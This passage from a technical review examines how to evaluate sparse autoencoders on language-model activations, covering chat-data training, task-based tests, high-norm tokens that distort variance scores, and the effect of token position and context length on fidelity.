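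Qwen2.5's scores might also be insensitive to the text because a tiny fraction of tokens dominates the reconstruction error, as Cagnetta and Acevedo found in some layers of Qwen3-8B. FVU could then stay steady while the error on ordinary chat tokens rises. Galichin and colleagues left out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which may have removed the problem. Grouping the remaining tokens by the length of their activation vectors and scoring each group separately would help show whether it did.

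### Training on whole conversations

If an SAE does worse on chats because it was trained on other text, the obvious remedy is to train it on chats. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that how the chats are fed to the model also matters. The usual method, which the paper calls block training, joins documents end to end and cuts the result into blocks of equal length, often 2,048 tokens. A block can start in the middle of one conversation and continue into another on a different subject. The model's attention layers can use all earlier tokens in the block, so the activations in the second conversation partly reflect the first.

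Their method, FAST (Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training), puts each conversation into the model's own chat template and runs it through the model separately, cutting it off at 8,192 tokens if necessary. It then mixes the activations from different conversations in a large buffer before training the SAE on them. The mixing is harmless because each activation has already been computed in the context of its own conversation.

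In an ICML 2026 paper, Li and colleagues compared three ways of training SAEs on seven chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They trained one SAE on blocks of the Pile, another on blocks of chats, and a third on the same chats with FAST. They used about 41 million tokens for each, far fewer than in the studies above, and measured reconstruction error on 5,000 conversations held out of training.

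The abstract gives errors as base-2 logarithms, 0.6468 for FAST and 5.1985 for a baseline, so the baseline's error is about 23 times as large. These figures cover only the special tokens at one layer of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the scores for that layer as ordinary mean squared errors, for SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty.

| Training text | Error on all tokens | Error on special tokens |
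|---|---|---|
| Pile, in blocks | 4.01 | 36.7 |
| Chats, in blocks | 2.78 | 2.85 |
| Chats, one at a time (FAST) | 2.62 | 1.57 |

Most of the improvement comes from switching to chats, which alone reduces the error on special tokens by a factor of 13. Keeping the conversations separate reduces that error by a further factor of 1.8, but it lowers the error over all tokens by only 6%.

Results for the other models are similar. Li and colleagues report 40 combinations of model, layer and dictionary size for this type of SAE. In all 40, chat blocks gave a lower error over all tokens than Pile blocks. FAST did better than chat blocks on special tokens in 37 combinations, but it did worse over all tokens in 9 of the 40, mostly on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

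FAST's advantage on special tokens may have more than one cause. FAST always starts a conversation at the first position, as in the tests, while block training starts most conversations partway through a block. If the chats in the blocks lacked the template, the block-trained SAEs would also have been trained on few or no special tokens.

Li and colleagues' averaging method also affects these comparisons. They average the error within each conversation and then across conversations, so a token in a short chat counts for more than a token in a long one. Short chats also have a higher share of special tokens, which gives those tokens extra weight in the all-token score.

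FAST's gain does not come from its longer context. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues limited FAST to 2,048 tokens, the same length as the chat blocks. The KL divergence after splicing was about 0.000026, almost the same as with the longer limit and about a third of the 0.000082 for chat blocks. They also placed 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation to test their theory that such text makes training noisier. The first hundred training steps became noisier by their measure, but the test didn't show how much this reduced the final fidelity.

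FAST does best on KL divergence in 11 of 12 configurations, all using JumpReLU SAEs, but has the highest divergence of the three methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These SAEs may not be very sparse. At the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct layer mentioned above, the error of the FAST SAE is about 17,000 times smaller with JumpReLU than with ReLU and an L1 penalty. A better activation function is unlikely to make that much difference, but a penalty too weak to limit the number of active latents probably could. Li and colleagues also used the same penalty strength for each training method instead of matching L0, so part of FAST's advantage could come from using more latents.

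FAST also did well on a test of whether the latents are interpretable. GPT-4o rated how consistent a pattern it could find in the text that activates each latent. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 21.1% of FAST latents received one of the top two ratings, compared with 10.2% with chat blocks and 7.0% with Pile blocks. This suggests that the gain on chats goes beyond reconstructing the special tokens, though the ratings used only the five strongest examples for each latent.

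### Tasks with a known answer

A task prompt can reveal damage that an average over running text hides, because success may depend on a single token. In an early test from 2024, researchers inserted public SAEs trained on OpenWebText into GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. They then gave the model 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for a missing word. The unmodified model got 26.6% right. SAEs in the early layers hardly changed accuracy, while those in the late layers lowered it noticeably.

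The loss on web text did not predict this order exactly. On OpenWebText, the SAE at layer 11 raised the loss slightly less than the one at layer 10. On LAMBADA, the loss was about the same with either SAE, but accuracy was lower with the one at layer 11.

Reconstruction error was no better at predicting which answers would change. The range of reconstruction errors was about the same for passages the model got right both with and without the SAE as for those where the SAE turned a right answer into a wrong one. In a few cases, splicing in the SAE made the right word less probable but still corrected the answer, because the probabilities of the competing words fell even more. Accuracy depends on which word is most probable, so it can stay the same after a large change in the probabilities or shift after a small one.

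Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied a narrower task on the same model. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified which attention heads (the components that move information between token positions) contribute most to this answer. They trained some SAEs on these heads' activations for such prompts, and others on the same heads' activations for OpenWebText.

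They measured success by the logit difference, the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one, which averages about 3.3 in the unmodified model. They used it to test whether a reconstruction is sufficient for the task and whether it is necessary.

For sufficiency, they replaced the activations $a$ of a group of heads with the reconstructions $\hat{a}$ and divided the resulting logit difference by the normal one. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction preserves the model's average preference for the right name. For necessity, they removed the reconstructed part and kept what the SAE had missed, using the activation

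$$\bar{a} + (a-\hat{a}),$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the mean over the task prompts. If the SAE has captured everything relevant, this should do as much damage as replacing the activation with the mean. With $D$ for the average logit difference in each case, the score is

$$1-\frac{|D_{\text{missed}}-D_{\text{mean}}|}{|D_{\text{normal}}-D_{\text{mean}}|}.$$

For example, suppose the logit difference is 3.3 normally, 0.3 when the activations are replaced with their mean, and 1.8 when the part the SAE failed to reconstruct is added back to that mean. Adding this part back recovers 1.5 of the 3 points lost, so the necessity score is 1 − 1.5/3, or 0.5. By this measure, the part the SAE missed is enough to preserve half of the model's ability to do the task.

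The SAEs trained on the task did well on both tests, but those trained on OpenWebText did not. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the task data is a better fit. They also built a dictionary by hand from labeled prompts, with one direction for each possible value of three facts: the name that should come next, the repeated name and the order of the two. Adding three of these directions to the mean gave reconstructions that were good enough for the task. The task therefore doesn't seem to need many directions, but training on OpenWebText didn't produce an SAE that preserved the necessary information.

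Moving from pretraining text to task prompts changes the data much more than moving from the Pile to chats. The prompts follow fixed templates, so an SAE trained on them covers very little variety and would probably be useless on anything else. The general SAEs that did poorly on the prompts were also of the older ReLU type, trained on a model with about 100 million parameters. Current SAEs may do better, but a good average score on web text would not show that they do.

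In all these comparisons, a lower reconstruction error counts as better. This is right when judging the SAE but can mislead when judging a prompt. In *On the Versatility of Sparse Autoencoders for In-Context Learning*, Cho, Kwon and Hockenmaier (2025) studied in-context learning, where the prompt includes a few solved examples so that the model can follow the pattern. Results vary with the choice of examples, and the researchers used the SAE's error to choose them. They found that prompts with a higher reconstruction error tended to give more accurate answers.

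For each question, they drew 15 random sets of examples and ran the model on each up to a chosen layer. They measured the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ at the last token, then had the model answer using the set with the highest error. As a check, they also tried the set with the lowest error. The sentiment scores in the table are averages of accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall. The third task is a set of multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics from the MMLU benchmark.

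| Model and task | Average over sets | Highest error | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, restaurant reviews | 80.73 | 83.77 | 78.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B, laptop reviews | 75.44 | 77.98 | 72.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU science | 63.94 | 65.20 | 64.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, restaurant reviews | 76.84 | 79.10 | 75.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, laptop reviews | 75.59 | 77.21 | 74.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU science | 45.83 | 47.15 | 44.36 |

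Both models are chat versions. The highest-error set beat the average in every row by one to three points, but the effect depends on the layer. At layer 21 of Gemma's 42, the lowest-error set did slightly better than the highest-error set on restaurant reviews.

Cho and colleagues found that, for the same question, the SAE's error was higher with prompts that gave more accurate answers. They propose that a good prompt makes the model draw on more knowledge, and that an activation holding more knowledge is harder to break into a few latents. The error was also higher in languages where the model was more accurate. However, it was lower on questions that the model answered correctly with every prompt they tried than on the other questions.

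There may be a simpler explanation, since the squared error is not normalized. If better prompts produce longer activation vectors at the last token, the error would rise even if the SAE reconstructed the same fraction of each vector. Ranking the prompts by vector length alone, and then by the error as a share of the squared length, would show whether the SAE adds any information. Without that comparison, a higher error on one of these prompts can't be taken as a sign that the dictionary fits it less well.

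## High-norm tokens and their weight in the variance score

Cagnetta and Acevedo found that a very small number of tokens can dominate a pooled FVU. These tokens, which occur in most language models, have activation vectors many times longer than those of other tokens.

### Where the long vectors come from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these vectors through models from the Llama and Qwen families in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). The extra length comes from massive activations, extreme values in a few of the vector's dimensions at a few tokens. One or two blocks early in the network write these values into the residual stream. Because the stream is a running sum, the values stay there through the middle layers, until a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of about the same size and the opposite sign. An SAE in a middle layer therefore receives them at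 full size.

The blocks that write them are usually feed-forward blocks. For an affected dimension, the block's output is roughly

$$\lambda\,(s^\top h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the block's input after rescaling to a standard length, $s$ is a fixed trigger direction and $\lambda$ is a very large constant. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$, so the block hardly changes them in that dimension. The affected dimensions all share nearly the same trigger, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. As a result, the long vectors all point in almost the same direction.

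The first token in a text sets off this mechanism almost regardless of what it is. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt and pushes it towards the trigger. Sun and colleagues tested this in seven models, and in each one at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Periods and newlines can also set off the mechanism later in a text, because many early attention heads attend mostly to the token itself, as they must for a first token.

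Massive activations often appear at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The model rescales each vector before an attention block reads it. Because a few huge dimensions dominate a high-norm token's vector, all such tokens look nearly identical after rescaling, and many attention heads attend to this near-constant vector by default. Sun and colleagues say that it works like a set of "implicit parameters", since it barely changes from one prompt to the next.

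The researchers who scored prompts and replies separately in July 2024 also counted high-norm tokens. They ran 100,000 tokens of the Pile through the base and chat versions of Qwen1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2B and Mistral-7B, and set a separate norm threshold for each model family. Between 0.05% and 0.22% of tokens exceeded the threshold. In both Gemma models, all of these were BOS tokens. In the base Mistral model, 63% were BOS tokens, 26% were the first newline in a text and 11% were paragraph symbols. In the Qwen chat model, 29% were BOS tokens and the rest were within the first ten positions. The researchers excluded high-norm tokens from most of their scores, partly because SAEs trained on one version of a model failed on these tokens in the other version.

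### Splitting the score in two

Since the long vectors share a direction, they can make that direction the largest source of variance in the whole set of activations. Let $v_1$ be the direction of greatest variance, also known as the first principal component. The reconstruction error $e = x-\hat{x}$ has a part along $v_1$ and a part at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras

$$\|e\|^2 = (v_1^\top e)^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2.$$

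The squared distance from the mean splits in the same way. Write $E_1$ and $E_c$ for the average squared errors along $v_1$ and outside it, and $V_1$ and $V_c$ for the corresponding variances. Then

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{E_1+E_c}{V_1+V_c} = w_1\,\frac{E_1}{V_1} + (1-w_1)\,\frac{E_c}{V_c}, \qquad w_1=\frac{V_1}{V_1+V_c}.$$

This is the split of total FVU given earlier, with $E_c/V_c$ as the content FVU, and it holds for any SAE on any data.

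Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents at the middle layer of several models and found that error along $v_1$ made up less than 0.3% of the total. The first term then almost disappears, which leaves

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}}{1-w_1}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, 99.888% of the variance lies along the top direction, which leaves a fraction of 0.00112 in the other directions. The SAE's total FVU is 0.00037, so it explains 99.96% of the variance. Dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.330, which matches the content FVU that Delisle and Tan measured directly. The SAE therefore leaves about a third of the variance outside the top direction unexplained, a fraction nearly 900 times the total FVU.

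| Model | Variance along top direction | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

Total FVU and content FVU rank the models very differently. Of the nine models in this test, Qwen has the lowest total FVU and the highest content FVU. Gemma-2-9B has the highest total FVU but the median content FVU. Comparing total FVU across models is therefore close to comparing how much of their variance lies in one direction.

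The gap also appears in SAEs that other groups have released, though it is usually much smaller. In Gemma Scope 2, content FVU is typically 2.1 times total FVU. One of its SAEs, for layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B with about 61 latents active per token, has a total FVU of 0.124 and a content FVU of 0.274. For the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the ratio is typically between 1.02 and 1.05.

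Part of the reason is preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation to a standard length before encoding it, which removes the extra weight of long vectors. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, Delisle and Tan found that the ratio was 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 after converting them back to their original lengths.

### Dropping the tokens can raise or lower the score

Content FVU removes a direction but keeps every token. An evaluator could instead drop the high-norm tokens, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did. Delisle and Tan tried this on Qwen Scope, a released collection of SAEs whose developers removed activations with extreme norms during training but did not specify the cut-off. The table shows three of its SAEs for the base version of Qwen3-8B, each labeled as having 50 active latents. The lower row for each layer excludes tokens whose activation norm is more than five times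 the median, about 0.8% of tokens.

| Layer | Tokens scored | Variance along top direction | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All | 99.7% | 1.021 | 178.4 |
| 7 | Below the cut-off | 2.9% | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| 18 | All | 99.1% | 0.225 | 20.8 |
| 18 | Below the cut-off | 2.5% | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| 30 | All | 75.0% | 0.074 | 0.295 |
| 30 | Below the cut-off | 7.9% | 0.284 | 0.308 |

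At layer 7, dropping high-norm tokens improves the total FVU from 1.02, slightly worse than always returning the mean, to 0.24. At layer 30, dropping them makes it almost four times worse, from 0.074 to 0.284. The layer 7 SAE reconstructs these tokens badly, and they account for nearly all of the error and the variance, so the total FVU in effect measures only how well it reconstructs them. At layer 30, they seem to add little error, so they must hold roughly three-quarters of the variance for the score to change this much. That makes the errors on ordinary tokens small relative to the total variance.

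Total FVU is most misleading at layer 18, where it is better with the high-norm tokens than without them. The SAE copies most of these long vectors' main direction but adds large errors in other directions. With all tokens included, the content FVU is 20.8, meaning that the squared error outside the top direction is more than 20 times the variance there. High-norm tokens can therefore distort content FVU too, because they can contribute error in every direction.

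The rule of dividing by $1-w_1$ also fails for these SAEs. At layer 7, it gives a content FVU about 345 times total FVU, but the measured ratio is 175. According to the exact formula, about half of the error at this layer lies along the top direction. The rule works only for an SAE that reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, which is unlikely if the SAE's training data left out the tokens that vary most along that direction.

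The choice of cut-off can also affect the score. At layers 7 and 18, cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length give identical scores. At layer 30, the cut-off of 20 times the median removes no tokens, so the total FVU stays at 0.074. Cagnetta and Acevedo set their cut-off on squared length, and it is equivalent to about 4.5 times the median length.

### Training with and without high-norm tokens

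Delisle and Tan tested whether leaving these tokens out of training gives a better dictionary for all the others. They trained SAEs without any activation more than ten times as far from the mean as the median activation, then compared them with standard SAEs, first on the tokens below the cut-off and then on all tokens. The last column shows the loss with the SAE spliced in at every token.

| Model | Training tokens | FVU, ordinary tokens | FVU, all tokens | Spliced loss |
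|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All | 0.094 | 0.004 | 4.11 |
| GPT-2 | Ordinary only | 0.093 | 3.53 | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | All | 0.129 | 0.009 | 3.20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary only | 0.128 | 0.080 | 3.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | All | 0.014 | 0.0004 | 2.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary only | 0.017 | 0.315 | 2.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | All | 0.174 | 0.044 | 3.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary only | 0.172 | 6.44 | 3.77 |

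Filtering high-norm tokens out of the training data improves the SAE's score on ordinary tokens by at most 1.5%, and in Qwen it makes that score 23% worse. On all tokens, filtering multiplies GPT-2's FVU by about 800 and adds 1.2 nats to its loss. High-norm tokens are rare, but later tokens attend to them constantly, so errors in reconstructing them affect those later tokens too.

Someone using a filtered SAE could avoid much of this damage by keeping the model's own activations at high-norm tokens, but the SAE would then leave those tokens unexplained. Delisle and Tan report the loss only with the activations at every token replaced, so their figures don't show how well keeping some of them would work.

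High-norm tokens aren't inherently hard to reconstruct. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) trained SAEs on 12 vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Some patches in these models, often in plain background areas, also have very long vectors. The researchers trained on four randomly sampled patches from each image and don't mention filtering them by vector length. In all 12 models, FVU was lower on high-norm patches than on all patches. For CLIP-B/16, which matches images with text, it was 0.021 on high-norm patches and 0.099 on all patches.

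The SAEs also used fewer latents on these patches, about 13 compared with an average of 30 for CLIP-B/16. This result in vision models is the opposite of what Naihin and Stambler expected from BatchTopK SAEs, the type used here. They expected long vectors to take a disproportionate share of the active latents.

However, an SAE can easily achieve a low FVU on a high-norm token. If most of the vector's length lies in one direction that hardly varies, the SAE can score well by copying that direction, even if it gets everything else wrong. Delisle and Tan measured the error outside the top direction for standard SAEs on text. In GPT-2, this squared error averaged 247 on high-norm tokens and 576 on ordinary ones, and in Pythia-1.4B it was also lower on high-norm tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it averaged 21,004 on high-norm tokens and 1,167 on ordinary ones. So for text models, training an SAE on high-norm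 tokens doesn't guarantee that it will reconstruct the rest of their content well.

Delisle and Tan also moved the massive activations out of the image patches in DINOv2-base, another vision transformer. They redirected the largest activations of 50 neurons to an extra token, called a register, that corresponds to no part of the image. The top direction's share of the variance across patches fell from 96% to 4%. An SAE trained on these patches explained 59% of their variance, compared with 98.7% for an SAE trained on the original ones. Content FVU rose much less, from 0.34 to 0.43, so most of the drop in explained variance came from losing a direction that was easy to reconstruct.

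### Taking the top direction out of the SAE

Delisle and Tan propose a repair that they call PC1 bypass. They find the top direction $v_1$ from a sample of training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what is left. When they splice the SAE into the model, they add the component back unchanged:

$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + \text{SAE}\big(x-\bar{x}-c\,v_1\big) + c\,v_1, \qquad c = v_1^\top(x-\bar{x}).$$

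The model still receives its massive activations, and the SAE no longer has to reproduce them.

This frees latents for other uses. On high-norm tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions that partly line up with $v_1$. On ordinary tokens it uses three or fewer in GPT-2 and Pythia, but 27 in Qwen. This higher number on ordinary tokens probably explains why Qwen benefits most from bypass, which reduces its content FVU by 33.9%, from 0.330 to 0.218, and its splice cost by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. In the other models, content FVU falls by between 0.8% and 4.9%, and splice cost by between 0.6% and 10.6%. The splice costs come from a single training run per model.

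The comparison slightly favors bypass, because $c$ is an extra number that the standard SAE doesn't have. Delisle and Tan therefore repeated it in four models with 63 latents plus $c$. Qwen kept nearly all of its improvement in content FVU, and the other three kept between 68% and 80%. In a separate GPT-2 test with equal budgets, the spliced loss was 4.116 with bypass and 4.114 without, so the small gain in reconstruction did not improve the model's predictions.

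Bypass has a larger effect on which latents seem important. Suppose an activation has length $a$ along $v_1$, and two latents point 60 degrees away from $v_1$ on opposite sides. If both fire at strength $a$, each contributes $a/2$ along $v_1$. Their sideways parts, about $0.87a$ each, cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. Many other sets of latents would work equally well, and TopK training doesn't favor any of them, so different training runs can produce different sets.

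Researchers often measure a latent's importance by deleting it and recording how much the loss rises. Deleting one latent of this pair leaves the other's sideways part uncanceled, which can damage the model badly. In five of the models, at least 43 of the 50 latents ranked most important this way had, on average, no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. With bypass, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 had a match in every affected model. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty mostly avoid the problem without bypass, because the penalty is lower for a single latent aligned with $v_1$, which needs less total strength.

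These results come from one preprint. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 2,048 to 32,768 latents on five million tokens of WikiText, in passages of at most 128 tokens. Training ran for 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations, so each activation was used about 16 times on average. The SAEs compared earlier on chats and the Pile were trained on 400 million tokens or more. Short passages also contain a larger share of first positions, which raises the top direction's share of the variance.

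Doubling the width of the GPT-2 SAE left the number of latents sharing the top direction almost unchanged, at about 64. This is some evidence against the idea that a larger dictionary would have latents to spare and so benefit less from bypass. Layer also matters. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the top direction holds only 11% of the variance, and the standard SAE's most important latents already recur from run to run.

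### What the model uses the top direction for

Content FVU would be the better score, and an evaluator could ignore total FVU, if models did not need the top direction. Delisle and Tan tested whether models need it by fixing its coefficient at the overall average, without using an SAE. They then fixed it at the average for each token position instead, and compared both results with the effect of removing a random direction.

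| Model | Normal loss | Fixed at overall average | Fixed at average for position | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 2.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |

Models clearly depend on this direction. Fixing it at its overall average ruins Qwen's predictions. In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, however, the average for each position works as well as the true value. Their predictions depend on a large value in the right place, and hardly on how that value varies between texts. The average for each position is not enough in Qwen and Pythia, probably because their high-norm tokens also occur later in a text, at places that depend on the wording.

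Delisle and Tan and, separately, Sun and colleagues also traced the signal in Qwen-2.5-7B to the same two feed-forward blocks, in the fourth and fifth layers. Delisle and Tan found that these had the largest output along the top direction of the earlier feed-forward blocks, and Sun and colleagues identified them as the source of the model's massive activations. Removing the top direction from the output of the fourth-layer block raised the loss from 2.58 to 10.1.

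The direction carries very little information about the meaning of the text. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on GPT-2's activations to recognize sentiment, news topics and emotions. Average accuracy was 80% with the full activations, 80% with the top direction removed and 38% with the top direction alone. Results were similar for the other models. This fits the description of massive activations as implicit parameters, which the model needs in order to run but which carry little information about a particular prompt.

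A model can also learn to do without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed where the network rescales its vectors. One version reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, went from 10.1 to 10.0. Massive activations therefore result from common design choices, but a model that has learned to use them will fail if an SAE reconstructs them incorrectly.

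Which variance score is better depends on the purpose. Content FVU better measures how well a dictionary captures what the model represents about a text. Total FVU includes a signal that the model needs, but weights that signal by its size, which may have little to do with how much it affects predictions.

Delisle and Tan's whitening experiments show that neither content FVU nor total FVU reliably predicts the spliced loss. Whitening rescales the activations before training so that directions with large variance no longer dominate. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced content FVU from 0.323 to 0.196 and the spliced loss from 2.50 to 2.46, but made total FVU 2.4 times as large. In GPT-2, it also reduced content FVU slightly and increased total FVU, but the loss rose from 4.11 to 4.14. The SAE with the lower loss therefore had the lower content FVU in Qwen and the lower total FVU in GPT-2.

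## Token position and context length

A token's position can affect how well an SAE reconstructs its activations. The first token in a sequence often has massive activations, and the next few have very little text before them. In a long text, later tokens may be at positions beyond any in the SAE's training data. A fidelity score averaged over all positions therefore depends on the length of the evaluation sequences.

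### Leaving out the first token

If massive activations occurred only at the first position, excluding that position from scoring would remove their influence. Delisle and Tan tested this on six models, using WikiText passages of up to 128 tokens. They found the direction of greatest variance for all tokens, again without the first position, and again without special tokens such as BOS. The table gives the share of variance along that direction in each case.

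| Model | All tokens | Without position zero | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59% | 2.85% | 2.85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run without BOS | 98.24% | 91.25% | 91.25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.52% | 66.73% | 14.87% |
| Gemma-2-2B, run without BOS | 8.79% | 8.69% | 8.72% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65% | 91.60% | 91.60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% | 99.68% |

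In GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual BOS token, just over 1% of tokens account for almost all of the effect, and dropping these BOS tokens solves the problem. Dropping BOS hardly helps in Pythia and Qwen, because other tokens also have massive activations.

Gemma's 66.73% may be an artifact of padding, the filler that makes all sequences in a batch equally long. Delisle and Tan dropped the first position of each padded sequence. If the padding came before the text, that position held BOS only in passages long enough to reach the token limit. This would explain why dropping it had no effect when they raised the limit to 512 tokens, which apparently no passage reached. Dropping the special tokens themselves reduces the share to 14.87%.

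Running the model without BOS, rather than only leaving BOS out of the score, has an effect that depends on the model. It removes the dominant direction in Gemma. In Llama, the direction becomes slightly more dominant and no longer depends on position zero, probably because later tokens become the attention sinks.

Leaving out the first position can also change which latents seem important. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiment with ten random starts, only 5.5% of the 50 most important latents had a close match in another run. When they kept the same trained SAEs but excluded the first position from the loss used to rank latents, 70% had a match.

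A reconstruction can also have a good variance score at the first position and still harm the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that first tokens were exceptionally easy to reconstruct relative to their size, yet splicing in the reconstruction harmed predictions more there than at other positions. This happened at layers where the first token's vector was more than ten times as long as the others. A vector ten times as long has 100 times the squared length, so a squared error of 1% for the first token is as large as an ordinary token's entire squared length.

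Gao and colleagues suggest that the large component helps the model predict later tokens, and that the final layer may subtract it before predicting the second token. That prediction would then depend on the small remainder of the vector, which an error of this size could overwhelm.

### One dictionary at three context lengths

Even if an evaluator scores every token, sequence length determines how much the first positions affect the result. Delisle and Tan show this with a released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, which has 32,768 latents and allows 32 to be active per token. They scored it on 100,000 tokens of WikiText, either split into separate chunks of 128 or 512 tokens or packed into 2,049-token contexts with separators between texts.

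| Context length | Tokens scored | Variance along top direction | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 128 | After the first | 80.0% | 0.040 | 0.203 |
| 512 | All | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 512 | After the first | 55.0% | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| 2,049 | All | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

The same dictionary explains 97.6% of the variance at the shortest context length and 88.1% at the longest. Total FVU is therefore about five times as high at the longest length, although content FVU, which leaves out the top direction, is slightly lower on the long contexts.

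The difference comes from the denominator. Suppose each chunk adds about the same amount of variance along the top direction, however long it is. If the SAE copies that direction almost perfectly, as it does here, then

$$\text{FVU} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{1+b/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in a chunk. The constant $b$ is the top-direction variance that one chunk adds, as a multiple of an average token's variance in all other directions. The 128-token result implies that $b$ is about 905. With the measured content FVUs, the formula then predicts a total FVU of 0.068 at 512 tokens and 0.123 at 2,049. The measured values are 0.063 and 0.119, so the number of chunks explains nearly all of the change.

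As chunks get longer, total FVU approaches content FVU, which is about 0.18 for this SAE. Published evaluations use sequences of both 128 and 1,024 tokens. By the same formula, going from 128 to 1,024 tokens would raise this SAE's total FVU from 0.024 to about 0.10.

Even without the first position, total FVU still doubles between 128 and 512 tokens. The remaining variance along the top direction falls by a factor of 3.3 relative to the rest when the chunks become four times as long. This suggests that each chunk also has a few high-norm tokens after the first, and that their number depends more on the number of chunks than on the number of tokens.

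The longest contexts join separate texts, so the comparison changes more than length. The small improvement in content FVU could come from this packing, the extra context or both.

The relevant length is the actual length of the sequences, which can be far below the limit an evaluator reports. When Delisle and Tan raised the limit from 128 to 512 tokens in their exclusion test, the top direction's share in Pythia-160M fell only from 92.4% to 91.1%. Most WikiText passages are short, so the average length rose only from about 77 to about 102 tokens. In the test with the released SAE, by contrast, most chunks were 512 tokens long.

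### Early tokens and growing context

Ordinary tokens near the start of a text are also easier to reconstruct, even when they don't have massive activations. Lieberum and colleagues measured this in 2024 with SAEs of about 131,000 latents at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. They scored each position in 1,024-token sequences separately and left out special tokens, so BOS did not affect the results.

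Reconstruction error started near zero and rose quickly over the first few tokens. In the residual stream, it then rose more slowly until it leveled off. For SAEs on attention outputs, error followed a similar curve but was almost flat after 100 tokens. For SAEs on the feed-forward blocks, it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention outputs become more complex as the preceding text gets longer, while feed-forward blocks mostly process short local patterns. They saw similar curves for other models, layers and dictionary sizes.

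These errors are not divided by the variance at each position. Activations at the second or third token may vary less because few words come before them, in which case FVU could change much less across positions than the raw error. The loss increase avoids this problem, but it was too noisy to give a clear curve. It seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens, mainly in the residual stream.

Gao and colleagues also found later tokens harder to reconstruct and proposed that the residual stream holds more features at later positions. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this. They ran text from the Pile through two language models and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position, roughly the number of independent ways they vary across texts. This dimension rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant in artificial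 data whose statistics did not depend on position.

SAE training takes no account of this growth. The usual objective adds up the same two terms for every token $t$,

$$\sum_t \left(\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2+\lambda R(f_t)\right),$$

where $f_t$ holds the latent strengths and $R$ is the sparsity penalty. Lubana and colleagues point out that minimizing this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable latents under the prior

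$$P(f_1,\dots,f_T)\propto\prod_t e^{-\lambda R(f_t)}.$$

Under this prior, tokens are independent and the expected sparsity is the same at the thousandth token as at the tenth. A TopK SAE activates a fixed number of latents per token, so it cannot adjust its sparsity late in a text.

Fixing the number of active latents can also cause a problem that fidelity scores don't measure. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, some nearly identical activations must use different sets of latents, even when the reconstruction error is low. A slow change in a story's meaning could then appear in the latents as a series of abrupt switches.

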